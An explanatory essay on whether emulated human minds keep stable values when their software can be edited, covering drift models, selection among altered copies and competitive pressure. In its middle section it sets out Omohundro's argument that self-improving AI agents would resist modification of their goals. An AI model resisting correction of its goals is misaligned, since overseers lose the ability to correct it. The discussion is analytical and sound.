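# Value stability in emulated minds when their software can be directly edited

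## What an emulated mind is and what editing it means

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a person's mind as software. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail and build a computer model from the scan. When run, this model, called an emulation, should behave much as the brain did. It would consist of stored numbers and rules for updating them, so anyone with access to the files could directly change how it works, without going through its senses or reasoning. Parents, friends and drugs already change what people care about, but they cannot rewrite a chosen connection in the brain. Nobody knows whether an emulated person's values would still change gradually and predictably once someone could make such edits, and the question is hard to study because no human emulation exists.

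### Scan, model, run

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the source of most of the field's vocabulary, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of what it does, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If a user asks about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will probably make something up. An emulation would find the memory where the brain had stored it, or report that there was none. Similarly, a diary-trained model can repeat a person's professed priorities without containing whatever produced them.

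To scan a brain after death, laboratory staff preserve it chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and image every section. Software then traces each neuron through the images and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. This produces a database of cells and connections. Modellers add equations for how each kind of cell responds to its inputs, and tune them against recordings from living brains. A computer then updates the state of every cell from moment to moment, while a simulated body in simulated surroundings supplies sensations and carries out movements.

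This procedure does not require a theory of thought. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that modellers need the low-level facts about a brain and the local rules by which its parts change state, and that the behaviour of the whole brain follows from these. For example, if synchronised oscillations help a brain bind concepts together, a correct model of its neurons will produce those oscillations even if the modellers don't know about them.

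The hypothesis depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that there must be some level between atoms and whole brain regions below which the details don't affect what happens above. Computers have this property, since their logic can be copied without copying their electric currents, but turbulent fluids do not. If brains are like turbulent fluids in this respect, emulation is infeasible. Most participants at the 2007 workshop behind the Oxford report expected the cut-off to lie between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them.

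The first people able to copy a brain into software and edit it may not understand what their edits do to the mind. Each connection strength would be a number in a file, and overwriting it would take no special skill. Working out how the new number affects a person's sense of fairness would require a theory that nobody had needed in order to build the emulation.

Researchers disagree about how wide this gap would be. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves concede that emulation needs some functional understanding, if only to decide which data matter and to test the result. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth expects it to need much more. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a set of discussion notes on Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, he thinks the first working emulation would make heavy use of cognitive neuroscience. If he is right, the first editors would know more about what they were changing.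 A working emulation would also be an excellent tool for closing the gap, but using it that way would require experiments on a mind.

### Kinds of edit

An edit is a change that someone makes directly to an emulation's software or stored state. The bluntest edits change a global setting. An operator might multiply the effect of one neurotransmitter at every receptor in the model, which is roughly what a drug does, except that the change would not be metabolized and would have no dose limit. Qualia Computing's *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017) reprints a passage by Bostrom on hedonic tone, the overall pleasantness of experience. He expects that it would be easy to adjust with digital counterparts of drugs or neurosurgery, so one could not infer how emulated workers feel from their working conditions. The simulated body has more settings of this kind, such as those for its adrenal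 glands.

An emulated mind that is easy to adjust may still be hard to adjust precisely. In *Superintelligence 22*, the host of an online reading group on Bostrom's book doubted that any virtual drug could move a mind from a flawed idea of human happiness to a truer one. The host added that people who could design such a drug would already understand how to specify values in general.

Other edits are local. To relieve a phobia, for example, an operator could damp a single pathway that carries fear signals. Researchers at Berkeley made a crude local edit when they silenced most of a simulated fly brain to keep it from interfering with feeding. The risk is an off-target effect, a change to something the edit was not meant to alter. A pathway that carries fear of spiders may also carry some of a person's caution on other people's behalf.

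An operator could also add or remove connections, for example by deleting the synapses that hold a traumatic memory. The operator would first have to know which synapses those are. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* reports that most of the neuroscientists surveyed agreed that memory has a physical basis, but there was little agreement on exactly what that basis is.

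The last method requires no understanding of the software being edited. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how experimenters could alter the software of many copies of one emulation, test each copy's performance, use the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. He expects most alterations to leave the copy cognitively impaired or mentally ill. A few might make it more productive, and a few would be enough because the successful copies could be easily duplicated. The experimenters would then have a better worker without knowing why it had improved. If they had tested only its output, they also would not know whether its values had changed.

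Learning and editing both change synapses, but in different ways. Experience arrives through the senses, and the brain's rules of plasticity (the rules by which connections strengthen, weaken, grow and vanish) limit how far it can alter any one connection. A person who hears an argument can also reject it. An edit changes connections directly, bypassing the senses, the plasticity rules and the person's chance to refuse. One commenter in *Superintelligence 22* argued that brains are robust to problems animals encounter, such as ageing and internal bleeding, but were never selected to withstand arbitrary changes to their parts. The argument is plausible, but the commenter gave no measurements to support it.

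Direct editing and ordinary learning can overlap. An edit that loosened the plasticity rules would have little immediate effect, but it would make every later experience change the mind more, and any resulting change of values would look like ordinary learning. Shulman imagines putting thousands or millions of copies through different courses of education and keeping the best. This involves no editing, but selecting among the copies gives the experimenters more control over the outcome than any school has.

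### Values and how they change

Values are the lasting priorities that guide what a mind chooses and approves of. They differ from moods, beliefs and skills. Someone can cheer up, change her view of the economy and learn the violin without changing her values. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) applies to emulations a definition by the psychologists Schwartz and Bardi, who describe values as goals that a person finds desirable across many kinds of situations, ranks by importance and uses as a guide. Schwartz and Bardi distinguish ten types, including power, security, tradition, benevolence (care for the people one deals with often) and universalism (concern for everyone, and for nature). Almost everybody holds most of them to some degree, so a change of values is usually a change in their order of importance. For example, a man who used to put his friends'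 welfare above his own standing, and now does the reverse, has changed his values even if he still likes his friends.

Feygin and colleagues assume that an emulation would begin with the values of the original person and then be shaped by its own experiences. Value drift is a gradual change in those values, whatever its cause, so either a long life or a long series of small edits could produce it. A value shift is abrupt and follows one identifiable intervention. Whether a change is gradual, however, depends on whose time is used to measure it. Shulman expects emulations to run at increased speeds, and one that ran a hundred times faster than a biological brain would live through ten years in about five weeks. Drift that seems normal to the emulation might therefore look like a shift to the people who work with it.

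The question of stability under editing breaks into three, and the answers need not agree.

Even without edits, copies of one emulation would not stay identical. Sandberg and Bostrom expect noise and chaotic dynamics to make emulations diverge from one another and from the original, while staying within the range one would expect of the original brain. That range is the natural baseline for measuring an edit's effect. An edit has changed a mind's values if edited copies differ from unedited ones by more than the unedited ones differ among themselves.

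A change is predictable if its direction and rough size could have been worked out from what was known beforehand. A large change can be predictable, as when an edit designed to make someone much more generous works. A small change can still be hard to predict, and if it affects a million copies of the same mind, it may matter more than a large change that was predicted. Forecasts can also be based on trials instead of theory. Someone who has already tried an edit on a thousand copies has a fair idea of what it will do to the next one, though those thousand copies have already undergone its effects.

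Software makes a change easier to detect and undo, because operators could keep an unedited copy for comparison or go back to a saved state, a stored snapshot from which identical copies can start. Going back erases what the emulation has learned since the snapshot, and it doesn't undo what the emulation has done in the world. Asking the emulation whether anything has gone wrong may be a poor test. Values guide what a mind approves of, so an emulation with altered values may sincerely approve of the alteration.

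### Where the technology stands

Researchers have completely mapped only small brains. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten full wiring diagrams of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has some 300 neurons, and several of the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest human piece is also about a cubic millimetre, and proofreaders have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The whole human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

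Recording activity is harder than mapping structure. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution, and the best worm recordings reach about half. This partly answers the sceptics' standard objection that there is still no convincing digital worm, even though the worm's wiring has been available since 1986. Max Schons, a physician who led the 2025 report, describes the objection in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. In his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, he replies that the worm twists too much for current methods to follow its neurons while it moves, so modellers lack the data to set their parameters. This explains the failure but does not show that better data would fix it.

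Human-scale simulations exist, but they are not emulations. In 2024 a group at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of real speed, for about five minutes of biological time. Schons notes that the group had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. He judges that no existing model of any animal contains all the components an emulation needs. The components modellers most often leave out matter directly for editing. Zanichelli and colleagues note that most models still omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that a drug-like edit would adjust. Their criteria for a minimal emulation also include full plasticity, without which a model cannot learn as a brain does.

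Schons thinks that a well-validated emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons could come within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and the first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions, with an error of 20 to 50 years on the human date. On the prediction site Metaculus, the 173 people who answered *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) gave a later date of November 2073, with a range of 2042 to 2207. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) uses a statistical model that gives even odds of emulation before 2059, if it ever arrives. The economist Robin Hanson quoted that result in Overcoming Bias' *Computing Cost Floor Soon* and objected that the model assumes computing costs will stop falling too soon. None of these dates deserves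 much weight, and they do not all refer to the same event.

Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because modellers will have to pool data from many brains. The result would be a human mind, but not a copy of any particular person's. He treats transferring an individual's memories and personality as a further, more speculative step. A generic emulation could still have values, and edits could still disturb them. But there would be no original person to compare it with, so it would have to be compared with its own earlier states.

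Nobody has edited an emulated human mind and observed the effect on its values, so all the evidence is indirect. Theoretical arguments can identify ways values could change, but we can't use them to estimate how often that would happen. Long-term surveys track people's values over decades, but nobody has edited those people's brains. Drugs, implants and injuries act on the brain directly, but far less precisely than software edits would, and there is never an identical untreated copy of the patient for comparison. Artificial networks can be edited and copied exactly, but it is unclear how much their behaviour has in common with human values.

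## Arguments about what editing does to one mind's values

The parts of the brain most closely tied to a person's values may also be the hardest to model accurately. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) compares emulation with gene editing, brain implants and other ways of making people far more intelligent. He thinks emulation is much more likely than the others to produce a human-like mind with distorted values. One reason he gives is that structures beneath the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, have an especially large part in what people want and fear. The physiology of these structures also varies more than the cortex's does, so modelling them accurately would take substantially more scientific work.

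His other reason is how modellers would fill the gaps in their data. They would copy what they could measure and settle the remaining details by trial and error, whereas in a living person an ordinary childhood helps to shape those details. He adds that researchers partly understand what happens inside a neuron within a second but know very little about processes that take longer than about five seconds. He thinks the kind of thinking we care about needs those slower processes.

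These problems would exist before anyone edited the emulation. An emulation with a badly modelled reward system might start with the wrong values or learn the wrong ones. The problems matter for editing because an operator would have to predict the effects of an edit from the same faulty knowledge. Benson-Tilsen gives no estimate of how much such errors would change a value. If a model had serious mistakes beneath the cortex, its makers might find them early because the failures would be obvious, such as never getting hungry or tired.

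Edits meant to raise intelligence have a further difficulty, which Benson-Tilsen calls Algernon's law. If evolution could have made a change to the human brain and did not, the change probably did nothing for reproductive success or reduced it. An edit that makes people cleverer must therefore bring some disadvantage, unless evolution could not have made that edit. The disadvantage may no longer matter. Extra energy use, for example, was a burden to our ancestors but would matter little to an emulation. However, an editor can't use the law to predict the disadvantage, which could be a loss of patience or of concern for other people.

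A more general argument is that nobody can hold fixed something they don't understand. An engineer who wants to improve a mind's abilities without changing its values has to be able to tell whether the values have changed. Without a theory of values, the engineer has only rules of thumb, such as checking that the edited copy still loves its children and keeps its word. Those rules come from experience with ordinary people and may fail for minds unlike any that have existed. Some writers conclude that any edit large enough to improve a mind much will also change its values.

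That conclusion seems too strong. A doctor can keep a patient's blood pressure steady without fully understanding circulation, because she can measure the pressure. The engineer likewise needs a good enough test of the mind's values, and a full theory is only one way to get it. The argument does show that keeping those values stable then depends on the test.

It is easy to design a bad test of whether an edit has changed a mind's values, because conduct can change when values have not. Someone who believes that pets deserve protection may come to regard cows as a kind of pet. She will then start protecting cows, though she cares about pets as much as before. An edit to her mental categories could have the same result, and a test based only on her conduct would wrongly record a change of values.

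Experimenters could also select for intelligence by Shulman's method of altering many copies and keeping the best performer, and would then get whatever values came with the intelligence. The altered emulation might eventually become intelligent enough to work out how to improve itself without further changing its values, possibly before they had changed much. Long intervals between rounds would give it more time to do this. But it would then be protecting the values it had by that stage, including any that earlier rounds had changed.

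The people who volunteered for this would not be typical either. A volunteer would have to accept that many copies of himself would be psychologically broken, and someone who can accept that may not take great care over his values.

### How far edits could reach

Hanson (2016) expects far less upheaval in *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy run by emulations, or "ems". He assumes that brains will still be poorly understood when ems arrive, so nobody will be able to reorganise an em usefully beyond a limited set of tweaks. He also expects ems to become less flexible with experience, as other complex adaptive systems do, until after a few centuries of their own time they can't compete with younger ems. If he is right, much of the change in their characters would be predictable, because ems would develop in familiar ways as they age, becoming more trusting, agreeable and conscientious,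 lying less, and preferring peace to excitement.

A limited set of tweaks can produce a great many minds. Hanson describes a stage at which 1,000 useful tweaks are available. "Useful" here means useful for work, which doesn't show how a tweak affects values. The tweaks form 499,500 possible pairs, and the number of ways to combine any or all of them has 302 digits. Operators who had tested each tweak alone would know what a combination does only if the effects simply added up. They would probably use a few at a time, but even then they would be relying on combinations that someone had tried.

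He has argued elsewhere that editing adds less to the danger than people suppose, because human values are already very plastic. Cultures have raised people with much the same brains to hold very different values, and he sees no obvious limit to how far values can vary. Emulations would inherit this plasticity, and direct modification might add to it. Others answer that human biology creates at least a strong bias towards certain values, whatever the culture. If they are right, editing could remove the bias itself, which no upbringing can do.

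Culture may also hold values in place less firmly than it used to. Hanson argues in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* that the world's cultures now drift faster, vary less and face weaker selection than they did centuries ago. His argument is about the norms of whole societies, but it would affect one mind indirectly, because the people around it would be less likely to notice or resist a change in its priorities.

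Hanson also expects little from editing because he believes brains are fragile. In his view, random changes will mostly do harm, and nobody understands brains well enough to choose changes that are better than random. Critics reply that brains look resilient, since many people still function after serious damage, and some after surgeons have removed a hemisphere.

This dispute is about whether an edited mind would still work, not whether it would keep its values. A fragile brain is safer in one way, because if a bad edit breaks it, the experimenters can see that something has gone wrong and will discard the copy. A resilient brain might survive the same edit and keep talking and working as usual, but care about different things. So if the critics are right, editing will be more useful than Hanson thinks, and its effects on values will be harder to notice.

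### An illustrative model of drift and selection

Much of the disagreement is about whether anything restores values after they have been disturbed. People who expect drift to keep growing point out that someone whose values have changed has no reason to want the old ones back. People who expect stability think that temperament, habit and the people around them restore the old values anyway. A small model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how much the outcome depends on whether this happens.

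The strength of a value such as generosity can be measured in standard deviations (SD), which describe how much people differ. With a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people are within one SD of the average. Suppose random events move an emulation's generosity by about 0.1 SD in a typical year, and 90 per cent of any deviation from its starting point carries over to the next year. If this year's deviation is x, next year's will be 0.9x plus a new shock.

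If many copies start from the same state and live separate lives, their variance V (the square of the SD) eventually levels off when V = 0.81V + 0.01. That gives a V of about 0.053 and an SD of about 0.23. If nothing pulls the copies back, each deviation carries over in full and the yearly variances add up. After 100 years the variance is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the SD is also 1.

| Share of a deviation carried over each year | Spread after 10 years (SD) | Spread after 100 years (SD) |
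|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 95% | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.32 | 1.00 |

After ten years the four cases are hard to tell apart, so a decade with little drift would be weak evidence that an emulation's values were anchored. The table also shows how an edit could do harm without immediately changing values. If it weakened the pull so that 99 per cent of a deviation carried over instead of 90 per cent, the copies' values would eventually spread about three times as far.

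The same pull can make a bad edit permanent if the edit moves a value's resting point, because the pull will then draw the value to the new point and keep it there. If an edit displaces only the value, half of the displacement will be gone in about seven years.

Selection differs from random drift because it can push the same way every time. Suppose experimenters make 1,000 variants of an emulation and keep the one with the highest ability. If ability has a bell-shaped distribution among the variants, the best of 1,000 will on average be about 3.24 SD above the mean. Suppose also that the alterations' effects on ability and generosity have a correlation of 0.2, a slight tendency to rise and fall together. The selected variant's generosity will then average 0.2 × 3.24, or about 0.65, SD above the mean. Benson-Tilsen uses the same calculation to estimate the gains from choosing among genomes.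 He takes a genetic score that explains about a ninth of the variation in IQ, which means the two have a correlation of about one third. Raising the score by 10 SD through selection would therefore raise IQ by about 3.3 SD.

The 0.65 SD is an average. Other influences on generosity also vary among the variants, so in about one case in four the winner would be less generous than the average variant. If the correlation were zero, the winner's generosity would be a random draw from the variants, so it could still change.

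These SDs measure variation among the variants, which might be much smaller than the variation among people. If it is a tenth as large, one round of selection moves generosity by about 0.065 of the SD among people, less than a typical year's random shock. But suppose the experimenters breed each generation from the last winner, the correlation stays the same and nothing pulls the value back. After 100 rounds, the expected shift is about 6.5 SD, with a random spread of only about 1 SD. The mind would predictably become more generous than almost anyone alive. With a correlation of −0.2, the same procedure would make it almost totally selfish.

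Experimenters could therefore predict the change only if they knew the correlation. They could estimate it from the variants themselves, with a standard error of about 0.03 for 1,000 variants. They could also protect generosity by accepting a less able variant. About 80 of the 1,000 would have generosity within 0.1 SD of the mean, and the most able of those would still be about 2.4 SD above average in ability. Both precautions require a sound measure of generosity, and neither would protect a value that nobody thought to measure.

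### Whether a mind would protect its values

The model treats an emulation as passive, but an emulated person who learned of an edit beforehand might refuse it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all AI systems able to improve themselves would try to protect their goals from modification. He represents goals as a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is.

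In his account, an agent chooses actions by predicting what they will do for its goals. A change to its own software affects everything it does afterwards, so it has reason to examine such changes closely. For example, an agent that loves books might consider an edit that would make it want to burn them. It predicts that it would then burn books, finds this terrible by the goals it has now, and rejects the edit, even though the edited agent would be pleased with the result.

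In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) allows three exceptions. An agent could have a goal that refers to its own stored goals and satisfy it by rewriting them. Storing a very large utility function could take so many resources that the agent would gain by deleting parts it never expected to use. An agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge and show it to its rivals, so that they would believe its threats and leave it alone. Omohundro thought the first two were unlikely in practice.

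The last exception may be the most relevant to people, who live among others and need their trust. Haggstrom (2020) describes a paper he wrote with the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on how this theory of goals fares when an agent has to deal with other agents. In one of their scenarios, an AI gives itself an enormous aversion to yielding to blackmail, in a way that convinces potential blackmailers that the change is real. An emulated person might accept an edit that made her unable to betray her colleagues for a similar reason, giving up part of her values to serve the rest.

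*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) puts Omohundro's argument into mathematical form and examines when it fails. The paper concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. An agent that fails to anticipate them may change its goals by accident, and one that judges the future by the goals it will have then has a reason to give itself goals that are easy to satisfy.

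An emulated person might not meet either condition. To anticipate the results of an edit, she would have to know how it would affect a brain that nobody fully understands. And people do not always judge the future by their present values. Some look forward to becoming parents partly because they expect to care about different things afterwards, and many would accept being edited into contentment if they thought only about how they would feel.

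A brain also stores no utility function for her to guard. Omohundro foresaw a version of this problem in the talk, where he says that designers may at first leave a system's goals implicit in some complicated algorithm. But he argues that a system that can reason about its own future will realise that later versions of itself will also want to make changes, so it will want to state its present goals clearly to ensure those changes serve them.

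For a human mind, stating the goals clearly could itself do damage. An emulated woman who wrote down everything she valued would leave things out, and a safeguard built on the list would not protect what she had omitted. Writing the list might also change her mind about some of the items. Most people would not accept any single formula as the whole of what they care about, because their values conflict and they settle the conflicts case by case. People also wish that some of their values were different, such as how much they care about status. Omohundro himself cites the human self-improvement industry, which he said was worth $8 billion a year at the time, as a sign of how strong the urge to improve oneself is.

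For human minds, his argument still supports a more modest claim, that people resist a change to their values when they can see it coming and object to it. This resistance would give some protection against crude edits that were openly described, but little against off-target effects that nobody had predicted, and none against an operator who didn't ask. It would also protect bad values just as effectively as good ones. A person made cruel by one edit would have the same reason to resist a second edit that would make them kind again.

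Better self-knowledge might make an emulated mind's values somewhat more stable. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an online essay about people whose brains have been extended with computers, argues that a person's values become more stable with introspection. According to the essay, humans can steer their own minds because they can observe them from the inside, though few seriously try and even fewer know the relevant neuroscience. They would get better at it as their general intelligence and understanding of the brain improved. An emulation could go further because, as Benson-Tilsen points out, its internal states could all be read, even if their meaning remained obscure.

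The essay acknowledges that some states are traps, easy for a mind to enter and hard to leave. Its examples are depression, in which people can't enjoy what they used to, though they want to, and a patient who neglected everything else to keep stimulating her brain through an electrode. Traps like these are disabling, so someone would notice. The essay's greater concern is changes that leave a person fully capable, such as a loss of empathy for people outside their own group.

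A capable person who had lost some empathy is also the hardest case for the essay's theory. Introspection would show her that she cared less about outsiders, but not that this was a fault, because she would be judging it by her current values. The brain also produces introspection, so an edit could distort that too. The essay has no measurements showing that more introspective people have steadier values, and its author admits having no method for predicting the less obvious traps.

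A commenter on the essay proposes looking for a different quality in the people to be enhanced: a record of keeping promises to their own disadvantage when they expected no reward. The commenter argues that general kindness can change its object as a mind develops. A much more intelligent mind might decide that the kindest thing was to use the world's resources for new and happier beings instead of existing people. A promise to particular people leaves less room for reinterpretation. The essay's author doubts that a mind made more powerful because of its kindness would go as far as killing anyone. A promise at least gives other people something definite to check, but an edit could weaken the disposition to keep promises as easily as it could weaken kindness.

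### A sequence of edits that each self approves

Protecting one's values one decision at a time may not be enough. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2012) explains why with a story about Gandhi in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, as Omohundro's argument predicts, because he is a pacifist and knows that people would die. Then someone offers him the same sum for a pill that would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anybody and the money could save lives.

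Suppose that any version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to 5 per cent more murderous, but no more. The original wants to take five pills and stop at 95 per cent. But after five pills, the man deciding about the sixth cares slightly less about pacifism and is content to go down to 90. The man at 90 is content to go down to 85, and so on until no pacifism is left. Each version approves of the step he takes, but the original would have rejected the final result.

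Some edits would be attractive even if nobody offered a bribe for making them. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala imagines a man who doesn't want to spend his life in a blissful stupor. After a bad day, he modifies his brain to feel just a little better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems less repellent to him, so he adjusts his brain a little more. Sotala argues more broadly that various constraints, including the inability to rewrite our own desires, keep humans in a small region of the space of possible minds. An emulated worker might be tempted by edits that made her more employable as well as happier.

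Both stories are compatible with Omohundro's argument, given the condition that Everitt and colleagues attach to it. An agent that anticipated everything would see that accepting the first pill leads to the hundredth, and would judge the whole sequence by its present values. The sequence goes wrong only for a mind that looks just one step ahead, or that sees the danger but can't bind its later selves. Human minds often fit that description. Alexander gives the example of playing a computer game at midnight when he has to work in the morning. He decides that ten more minutes won't matter, then decides the same thing at ten past twelve. Time and impatience keep changing which choice looks best to him, even though nobody has edited his mind.

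Human minds fit the story less well in other respects. Gandhi knows exactly what each pill does, while an emulation would have to rely on a forecast, and one unexpectedly large step might alarm it enough to stop. Gandhi's willingness to go on depends only on how pacifist he is at the time. A real person may also refuse because of a promise, because of what his friends would think, or because he sees himself as someone who doesn't take such pills. These motives could last for some time after the value itself had begun to weaken.

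The story also assumes that the pills' effects never wear off. In the drift model, a tenth of any displacement fades each year, so the result depends on how often Gandhi takes a pill. If he took one a year, his reluctance would never fall below about 90 per cent of its original level, because he would eventually recover as much each year as he lost. If he took one a month, it would be gone in about 20 years. Slow editing would therefore be safer than fast editing, unless each pill also moved his resting point, in which case waiting between pills would not help.

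Alexander's remedy is to choose a stopping point in advance and set a penalty for passing it. He calls this a Schelling fence, after the Schelling point, which here means an arbitrary boundary that becomes important because everyone concerned treats it as the dividing line. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he didn't trust his oath, he could hand the things he treasured most to a friend, with instructions to destroy them should he ever take a sixth. He would then collect five million dollars and remain 95 per cent as pacifist as he was. His later self would resent the arrangement and would prefer to have set the fence at 90 per cent.

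An emulation could have an earlier version of itself, instead of a friend, check its edits. The commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests that a mind should alter itself in small parts and leave behind a previous version that can study the result and undo it. The older version still has the original values, so it would object to later edits even when the edited version did not. The commenter says this works much better if the edited version remains honest with its examiner. The edited version may also understand things the older one doesn't, so the older one may reject real improvements because they look strange.

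The commenter therefore thinks that some version of the mind must be free to revise the entire arrangement, since a fixed procedure would eventually become an empty formality. But revising the arrangement is also a kind of edit. If newer versions can revise it, they can change the limits it sets, and each version may want to change them only slightly.

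## Arguments about competition between edited minds

An emulated person who refused every risky edit would keep her values, but she might not earn enough to go on running. Shulman argued in 2010 that competition could spread edits that change values even if most emulations disliked them. A lineage is an original emulation and all the copies descended from it. As some lineages grow and others vanish, the population's typical values change, even if no individual changes her mind.

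### How competition could spread risky edits

Training each human lawyer takes decades, but a firm with one emulated lawyer could make a thousand more for the price of the hardware. Shulman reasons that as long as skilled emulations earn more than their hardware costs to rent, someone can profit by copying them. The extra copies lower wages by adding to the supply of labour, and because they all need computers, hardware rents rise. Copying stops being profitable once wages are at subsistence level, only just covering hardware, bandwidth and other running costs.

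Hanson said in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that this wage would cover the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra pay is needed to get two productive emulations competing for the same type of job. If a million copies share the cost of one education, training adds almost nothing to each copy's wage.

When wages are near subsistence, a small difference in productivity can decide who survives. A lineage that gets 5 per cent more work out of the same computer can pay up to 5 per cent more rent. Its rivals earn only enough for the old rent, so if it bids up the rent, they must match the improvement or stop running.

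To illustrate how fast an edited lineage could spread, suppose it starts as 1 per cent of the population and grows by 5 per cent more than the others each time the economy doubles. It reaches about 10 per cent after 50 doublings, 57 per cent after 100 and over 99 per cent after 200. If the economy doubled every month, which Hanson thinks possible, 100 doublings would take a little over eight years, compared with 2,000 years if it doubled every 20 years. Hanson expects a typical emulated office worker to run at a thousand times human speed, so she would experience those eight years as more than 8,000.

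The extra productivity could come from Shulman's method of altering many copies and keeping the best. Most alterations would do harm, so he considers it essential that experimenters can delete the failed copies and reuse the computers for new trials. If one alteration in a thousand raises output by 5 per cent, and each takes a week to test, the search uses about 19 years of one copy's running time. A lineage of a million copies would then gain 50,000 copy-years of work every year, making up for the time spent on the search in a few hours.

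With the same numbers, being able to delete failed copies matters much less to a large lineage than to a small one. If the experimenters had to keep every failed copy running for 50 years, the search would use about 50,000 copy-years. The lineage of a million would recover that in a year, while a lineage of a thousand would need a thousand years. A rule against deleting failed copies might therefore stop small experimenters without stopping the largest ones.

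The last step concerns edits that raise output but also make insanity or a change of values more likely. A cautious lineage could refuse them, but if its competitors accepted them and became more productive, it would lose its share of the market and perhaps its hardware. Shulman concludes that competition could force such edits on nearly everyone. He imagines this producing a population that earlier humans and emulations would have thought worthless.

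Competition would select against some kinds of damage more than others. Hanson expects employers to want little variation in productivity among workers but a lot among trainees, since they can copy only the best trainee. Employers would thus have good reason to weed out copies whose insanity disrupted their work, but much less reason to reject a copy that had stopped caring about strangers but still did its job well.

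### What selection could remove

Shulman takes his worst outcome from Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which argues that evolution does not generally tend towards things we value. Humour, for instance, may have survived because it helped our ancestors make friends and attract partners. If it stopped giving an evolutionary advantage, selection could remove it, however much people enjoyed it.

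Bostrom describes two ways this might happen among uploaded minds. They might hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules that do each job better, until no whole conscious mind remained. Or they might stay conscious but give up love, play and art for continuous work. His later book *Superintelligence* returns to the first possibility. *Superintelligence 18* summarises the possible outcome as an advanced civilisation on Earth with nobody there to benefit.

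Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that emulations would at least start with mostly human desires, including those that no longer serve a purpose. He expects the brain's complexity to protect its major capacities from selection. In his book, he writes that emulations are more likely to have weaker inclinations towards things like art, sex or parenting. The features that support social interaction, or that humans share with most mammals, should last longest.

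This is milder than Bostrom's picture, but it should not reassure anyone concerned about values. A mind could keep every capacity needed to raise a child but no longer want one. It might also be easier to weaken someone's desire for leisure than to make them better at engineering. If so, some of the most profitable edits would raise output by deliberately changing values.

Selection doesn't always remove values that are a disadvantage to act on, because the minds that hold them may be able to wait. The usual example is space colonisation. Shulman repeats Hanson's warning that competing colonists might evolve to use almost everything they acquired to expand faster. But colonists who wanted happy lives could also expand at nearly full speed and use most of the resources for happiness later. Waiting is harder for workers on subsistence wages, who may never get a chance to relax and who, if they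 have to resist a wish for a holiday, also compete with workers who have had that wish edited out.

### Lineages with shared values

Competition might also reward stable values. Shulman expects it to favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. For example, a group could save the state of one member when she is most alert, start a copy from it for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. He estimates this could multiply output several times on jobs of less than about an hour. Most people would try to escape deletion, so the method suits copies who care more about the group than about themselves.

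Shared aims would also help a group profit from its discoveries. If an improved emulation copied itself without limit, it would drive down the wages that its improvement could earn. Pirates would also have a strong incentive to steal it, because labour would be a large part of every firm's costs. Members of a superorganism could agree to keep their numbers low without a court to enforce the agreement. Their values would have little time to diverge, because they would all start from the same saved state and fresh copies would replace them before experience changed them much.

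Shulman thinks some people already have the outlook this requires. He cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. The survey did not ask about deleting one of two copies that have already lived apart, which is closer to what superorganisms would do. But a person could accept deletion without believing that she survives in her copies, just as soldiers give their lives for causes.

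Editing could make an emulation's copies care more about each other. An emulation who cares equally about two future copies of herself will do best by her own standards if each copy cares as much about the other as about itself, so she has a reason to edit them before they start running. The resulting group would have stable values because of this editing.

Stable values are not necessarily good ones. A superorganism could preserve a commitment to liberal democracy or to permanent dictatorship, and Shulman discusses both. He thinks superorganisms would make unrestrained competition less dangerous, because they could coordinate to end it, but would make it easier for one group to impose bad values on everybody. They might also form only after competition had changed the values they went on to preserve. He advises choosing, testing and cultivating the earliest emulations with great care, since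 their values could end up in billions of copies.

A superorganism that never updated its saved state would fall behind, but each update would bring in some of what a copy had learned or become. Its values would stay fixed between updates but could drift over many updates.

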